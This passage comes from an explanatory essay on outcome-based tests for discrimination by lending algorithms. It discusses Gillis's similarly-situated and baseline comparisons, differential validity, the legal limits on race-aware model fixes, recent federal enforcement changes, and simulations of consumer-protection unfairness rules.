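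The audit covers one platform, uses estimated race, and can't detect discrimination by a lender that rejects minority applicants at random but prices the remaining loans fairly. Coots and colleagues cite Gillis in support of judging algorithms by outcomes, but a lender could pass their test and fail hers. If a regulator treated borrowers with the same income and credit score as similarly situated, Black borrowers on this platform might still pay more than comparable white borrowers. Under the profit test, that difference would be acceptable as long as it reflected the borrowers' risk of default, even if past discrimination had raised that risk. Gillis leaves it to the regulator to decide whether default risk justifies the difference.

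### Predictions that are less informative for some groups

Gillis has since argued that comparing approvals and prices is not enough. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, describe a hypothetical lender that uses very accurate risk scores for one group and flips a coin for the other. Suppose half the applicants in each group would repay, and the lender approves half of each group. The approval rates are equal, but nearly all the applicants who would repay get loans in the first group, while only half of them do in the second.

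Caro and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "differential validity" and focus on the approval rate among people who would repay. They think the problem is common because credit scores are noisier for minority applicants, who often have shorter or thinner credit histories. Some of these applicants get scores that are too low and are refused loans or overcharged. Others get scores that are too high and take on debts they can't repay.

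Gillis's price test would detect only some of this. Noisy predictions tend to push prices toward the average, so a group's prices might cover a narrower range even if the mean was the same. Her definition of equal treatment compares the whole range of prices, so it could reveal that pattern, but not whether the people who paid less were the ones who would have repaid. That requires repayment records, which don't exist for hypothetical borrowers or for applicants whom real lenders rejected. Caro and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They also warn that making predictions more equally accurate can widen gaps in approvals or prices, so a regulator might have to choose between equal accuracy and smaller gaps.

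The combined test can also be wrong when accuracy differs between groups. Gaebler and Goel show that if a lender can tell good risks from bad ones more easily in one group, that group may have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate under a single cutoff. The test would then indicate discrimination that had not occurred.

### Better than what?

Gillis also asks whether an algorithm widens or narrows disparities, and the answer depends on what the regulator compares it with. Her main example is Upstart, an algorithmic lender. In 2017 the CFPB sent Upstart a letter saying that it did not plan to take action against the company, and it later reported Upstart's results. Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional model that used standard credit variables without machine learning. Gillis thinks this kind of comparison should be at the core of fair lending analysis.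 When the CFPB renewed the letter in 2020, it also required Upstart to report how accurate its predictions were for each group and how its model compared with others in giving people access to credit.

A traditional baseline has the advantage of not holding algorithms to a stricter standard than the lenders they replace, but that standard can be low. Caro and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which federal agencies found that dealers working with the auto lender Ally had added 0.29 points more to Black borrowers' interest rates than to those of white borrowers with similar base rates. Against that baseline, an algorithm that added 0.20 points would count as progress. Gillis acknowledges that the status quo may be too low a standard in the long run and suggests raising the baseline as the technology improves, but she doesn't say how a regulator should choose the next one.

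Kim's argument in *Race-Aware Algorithms* bears on this choice, although she was writing about white people's claims of reverse discrimination, not Gillis's test. Building a model involves many decisions, and different decisions can produce models that perform equally well but treat individuals differently. She argues that because no single model is correct, there is no clear baseline for judging one that designers have changed to reduce bias. A person who would have done better under an earlier version had no right to that version. The same reasoning weakens a lender's defense that its algorithm is better than the old one, because the lender could have chosen many others.

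Disparate impact law already allows this comparison in its last step, which the Supreme Court set out in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). At that step, the plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative, which in lending could be another model that works about as well with a smaller disparity. Credit cases have rarely reached this step, so courts have said little about how much accuracy a lender must give up or how hard it must search for alternatives. Caro and colleagues cite recent work by Emily Black and others arguing that a less discriminatory alternative probably exists for nearly any lending model.

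Finding a model with a smaller gap between racial groups may take a deliberate search, since the varied models in Gillis and Spiess's simulation differed little in how they treated those groups. A lender that builds thousands of models has a better chance, but it would need to test the one with the smallest gap on new borrowers, since the gap in the original sample may be small partly by chance.

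An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a traditional model charges Black borrowers 0.40 points more than similarly situated white borrowers, and a new algorithm reduces the gap to 0.30 points. The lender could have built another, equally accurate algorithm with a gap of 0.20 points. The new algorithm passes when compared with the traditional model, because it removes a quarter of the gap, but fails when compared with the alternative, because its gap is 50 percent larger. A regulator that banned the new algorithm might send the lender back to the traditional model and its 0.40-point gap, so it would do better to require the alternative.

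## Does the test fit discrimination law?

A price gap alone doesn't establish whether a lender has broken the law. Gillis connects each of her two questions to a different kind of discrimination. Comparing an algorithm with a baseline fits the view that disparate impact law exists to limit harmful effects, even unintended ones. Comparing similarly situated borrowers is legally bolder, because she offers it as a way to detect disparate treatment.

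### Outcomes as evidence of disparate treatment

Gillis thinks disparate treatment covers any use of a protected trait as a criterion, whatever the motive. She doubts that inspecting inputs can reveal such use, so she calls comparing borrowers' prices a "second-best" method. Any price gap between similarly situated borrowers who differ in the trait counts as evidence that the lender used it.

Courts already draw similar inferences about human decision-makers. Since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an employment case, plaintiffs who can't prove what an employer was thinking have been able to point to how it treated others with similar qualifications. Some courts have extended this method to lending, although Judge Richard Posner was more skeptical in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998). An employer can respond by giving another reason for its decision. Gillis's test leaves less room for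 that response because the similarly situated set fixes in advance which reasons count.

A price gap can also exist without disparate treatment, and disparate treatment can exist without a price gap. Suppose a regulator treats borrowers with the same income and credit score as similarly situated. A lender with no data on race adds one percentage point to the rate of anyone with less than $1,000 in savings. Sixty percent of Black borrowers have less than that, compared with 30 percent of similarly situated white borrowers, so Black borrowers pay 0.3 points more on average. The lender may fail the test, although changing a borrower's race would not change the price. If the lender then obtains data on race and takes 0.3 points off every Black borrower's rate, the average gap disappears, but race now affects what each Black borrower pays.

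Gillis could reply that savings are a proxy for race in the first case, and that her definition compares the whole range of prices, which would still differ in the second. But savings also help to predict default, and the test can't show which explains the surcharge. A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate a lender but weak proof of disparate treatment. When race is itself an input, a regulator with access to the model can check more directly by changing only the borrower's race and seeing whether the price changes. Gillis's second-best evidence is therefore mainly useful for proxies. A lender that chooses a proxy to target race is committing disparate treatment, but this is much less clear when a lender's algorithm picks up a correlation nobody was looking for.

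### Which policy caused the gap?

Disparate impact law has a causation requirement, although it doesn't require proof that anyone used race. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a nonprofit argued that Texas had steered tax credits for low-income housing toward mostly Black neighborhoods. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but held that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused the disparity. Gillis cites this requirement as one reason outcomes have rarely decided cases.

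Yunsieg P. Kim and Jacob Eisler would meet it by treating the whole algorithm as the policy, although their 2026 essay, *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, doesn't mention Gillis. They contrast two employment cases. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made the disputed decisions in different ways. In 2025, a federal court called the software company Workday's AI system for recommending job applicants a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. The ruling addressed whether applicants could sue together, not whether the system had discriminated, but the same reasoning would help a plaintiff challenge a pricing algorithm.

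Kim and Eisler disagree with Gillis about the rest of the procedure. Gillis calls the burden-shifting framework "unsuitable" for algorithms. She points out that if any business purpose is a sufficient justification, a lender can arguably defend any algorithm that improves its predictions. Kim and Eisler think algorithms make the framework easier to apply. A manager can defend a decision as an overall judgment, but a company that uses an algorithm has to explain why its model needs particular features and weights, and it will struggle if its own engineers don't know. A plaintiff can then propose a specific change, such as dropping a feature or retraining on better data, and measure the result.

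Gillis is more convincing about the business justification, because a lender may not have to explain each weight if a court accepts evidence that the whole model predicts default well. Kim and Eisler are more convincing about alternatives, because a lender can retrain a model and rerun last year's applications but can't do the same with a loan officer.

Their practical proposals are close to hers. They would let civil rights groups test algorithms with made-up applicants, as they have long sent testers to landlords, and would require companies to report outcomes by group. They would also let regulators demand aggregate results without seeing the source code. They blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information. Rejected applicants often don't know that an algorithm was involved, and they see only their own results. Gillis's test would supply the missing comparison only if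 someone had the legal authority to make lenders take it.

### May a lender use race to repair its model?

A lender that fails the test has to change something, and leaving race out can widen price gaps, as Gillis and Spiess's credit score example showed. But a fix that uses race might be disparate treatment. Before *The Input Fallacy* appeared, Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had argued that the law is less of an obstacle than people assume. Gillis cites Hellman's article for its attention to outcomes and thanks her for comments.

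*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) begins with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates.

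For example, suppose a tool rates people in two groups as high-risk or low-risk, and in each group 60 percent of those rated high-risk and 20 percent of those rated low-risk reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the tool must have rated 75 percent of that group high-risk, including 60 percent of the people who never reoffend. If 30 percent of the second group reoffend, it must have rated 25 percent of that group high-risk, including 14 percent of those who never reoffend.

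Hellman argues that the company's measure concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is usually about how to act. She thinks a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a sign of possible unfairness but not unfair in itself. She argues that the best remedy is to make the predictions more accurate, and that using race can help.

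She distinguishes two ways to use race. With different thresholds, a court might release Black defendants with scores up to seven but white defendants only up to six, so two people with the same score would be treated differently because of race. With different tracks, the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the algorithm uses race to determine which other facts matter. Unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and the algorithm would then count it only for white defendants. A lender could likewise give less weight to finance-company loans for minority borrowers if those loans predicted their risk less well.

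Hellman argues that using a racial classification is only sometimes disparate treatment, which could allow an algorithm to put borrowers on different tracks by race. Her argument focuses on the Constitution, which binds governments, so it applies to private lenders mainly by analogy. The distinction may also matter less to borrowers than to lawyers, because two borrowers with identical records could still pay different prices if the algorithm put them on different tracks.

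Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* starts from the many lawful ways people already consider race. Employers may try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, for example, and institutions routinely collect demographic data. Kim applies the same reasoning to building a model. Designers can collect better data if they notice that their training data underrepresent Black people, or choose another target if they find that they are predicting the wrong thing. She argues that neither step is discrimination, because the designers are removing an unfair obstacle rather than preferring individuals of one race.

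Kim and Hellman use the term "racial classification" differently. Hellman thinks some racial classifications are not disparate treatment and do not trigger the strictest review. Kim reserves the term for uses of race that do trigger it, so she would not call better data collection a racial classification. They could therefore agree that a step was lawful but disagree about whether to call it a racial classification.

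Models that receive a person's race when they make a prediction are harder cases. Kim places some of these in a legal gray area, although she sees strong arguments that they are not disparate treatment either. Hellman's different tracks would usually fall in this gray area, because choosing a track requires a person's race. Coots and colleagues took a stricter view in their lending audit, writing that using race to correct the platform's model would be unlawful.

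Kim thinks both Jason Bent and the team of Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang concede too much by defending race-aware algorithms under the Supreme Court's affirmative action cases. A lender that relies on affirmative action law accepts that its model needs special justification, and the standard is demanding enough to discourage companies from looking for bias. In her view, a court should first ask whether the designers discriminated at all, especially since there was no single correct model for them to depart from.

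The order of those questions became more important after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision badly weakened defenses based on affirmative action. It did less damage to Kim's argument about data and targets, because a designer who collects better data isn't making a decision about an individual, as a university does when it considers an applicant's race. A model that receives race at prediction time is closer to what the Court rejected. The Constitution doesn't directly bind private lenders, but Kim and Eisler note that the Court held Harvard, a private university, to the constitutional standard through a civil rights statute. They warn that detecting more disparities could create pressure to fix them in ways that the Court's recent decisions restrict.

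Pauline Kim has since worked on an approach that relies less on justifying such repairs, as a co-author of Emily Black's 2024 article on less discriminatory algorithms. Under this approach, a lender could use data on race to compare equally accurate models, then choose one that does not use race as an input. Gillis's test could help with the comparison before the lender offered any borrower a price, whereas the firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken the exam.

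### What federal agencies now enforce

The Trump administration rejects even some repairs of this kind. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the federal employment regulator, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts applied that view to lending, a lender that dropped an input because of a racial gap might commit disparate treatment. Dropping such inputs was the most common repair that Black and colleagues heard about in their interviews. Kim would classify many such changes as lawful.

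The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer could justify a practice by showing that it was rational or helpful for a valid purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one. Gillis also uses unequal outcomes as evidence of disparate treatment, but she would let a regulator act on an unexplained price gap. Under the office's standard, a lender could probably answer that its algorithm helped predict default.

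The opinion concerns employment and is not a court ruling. Much of its support comes from separate opinions by individual justices, including Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion also leaves private and state-law claims in place.

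The change at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau affects lenders more directly. Regulation B had recognized an "effects test," another name for disparate impact, since 1977, and the rule that took effect in July removed it. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The court will not have all the written arguments until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court.

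The new rule also makes it harder to use race openly. Regulation B permits special-purpose credit programs, which lenders can design for groups that have had trouble getting credit. According to Rouzer, the rule prohibits some that address racial disparities. The two groups that sued in October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, are challenging that restriction too.

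The bureau is thus no longer likely to use Gillis's test. In spring 2026 it told Congress that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Gillis designed her comparison of similarly situated borrowers for cases in which direct evidence is unavailable. She mentions that regulators could have lenders run the test themselves. A lender could also run it voluntarily to prepare for private lawsuits over mortgages. But private plaintiffs would need access to the algorithm to run it, and they usually couldn't demand that access before filing a lawsuit.

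### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Gillis has looked for another legal basis in consumer protection law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) compares disparate impact with the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Borrowers can't change their race and can rarely see how an algorithm priced their loans, so the second of these three conditions is probably the easiest to meet.

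The researchers trained hundreds of models on each of three datasets: incomes from the 1994 US census, German credit records, and mortgage applications from the Boston area. They measured each model's accuracy and the gap in favorable predictions, such as loan approvals, between white and nonwhite people or, in the German data, between men and women. For each dataset, they chose one model as the lender's and asked which of the others would be allowed as a replacement under each doctrine. This comparison resembles Gillis's baseline question, but it uses the raw gap without adjusting for similarly situated borrowers.

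For disparate impact, they set a limit on how much accuracy a lender could lose, ranging up to two percentage points. For unfairness, they required the reduction in the gap to make up for any lost accuracy:

*accuracy lost* ≤ *c* × *reduction in the gap*

They tried values of *c* from 0.25 to 1. At 0.25, a model that lost one point of accuracy had to narrow the gap by at least four points.

Some models passed under each doctrine but failed under the other. In the census data, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points and lost less than a point of accuracy. It passed the looser disparate impact limits but failed every version of the unfairness rule. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, more than any of the disparate impact limits allowed. The unfairness rule could allow a loss of that size if the gap shrank enough.

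These differences follow largely from the formulas, since one sets a fixed limit and the other allows a trade-off. Gillis and colleagues present the formulas as possible readings of the law. In the mortgage data, one alternative was both more accurate and less unequal than the lender's model, but the researchers had deliberately started from a model that others could beat on both measures. They also considered that the doctrines might require different amounts of harm. If a 10-point gap were enough for disparate impact but unfairness required 15 points, the lender's model in the German data would have violated only the disparate impact doctrine.

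The choice of doctrine would matter more if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's requirement that an alternative be equally effective. In the census and German data, the lender's model was the most accurate one the researchers found. Any less accurate model would fail that requirement, however much it narrowed the gap, but could still be accepted under the unfairness rule.

Federal agencies are unlikely to test this theory soon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used its unfairness authority against discrimination in 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport. One commissioner objected, arguing that Congress had not written an antidiscrimination statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted the theory the same year, but a federal court struck down its guidance in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. In August 2026 the FTC stopped enforcing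 disparate impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Gillis and colleagues therefore place more hope in the states. All fifty have laws against unfair or deceptive practices, although seven exempt most lenders. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban on unfair financial practices. A state that used Gillis's test to enforce these laws would still have to decide how large a price gap counts as a substantial injury and how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce the gap.
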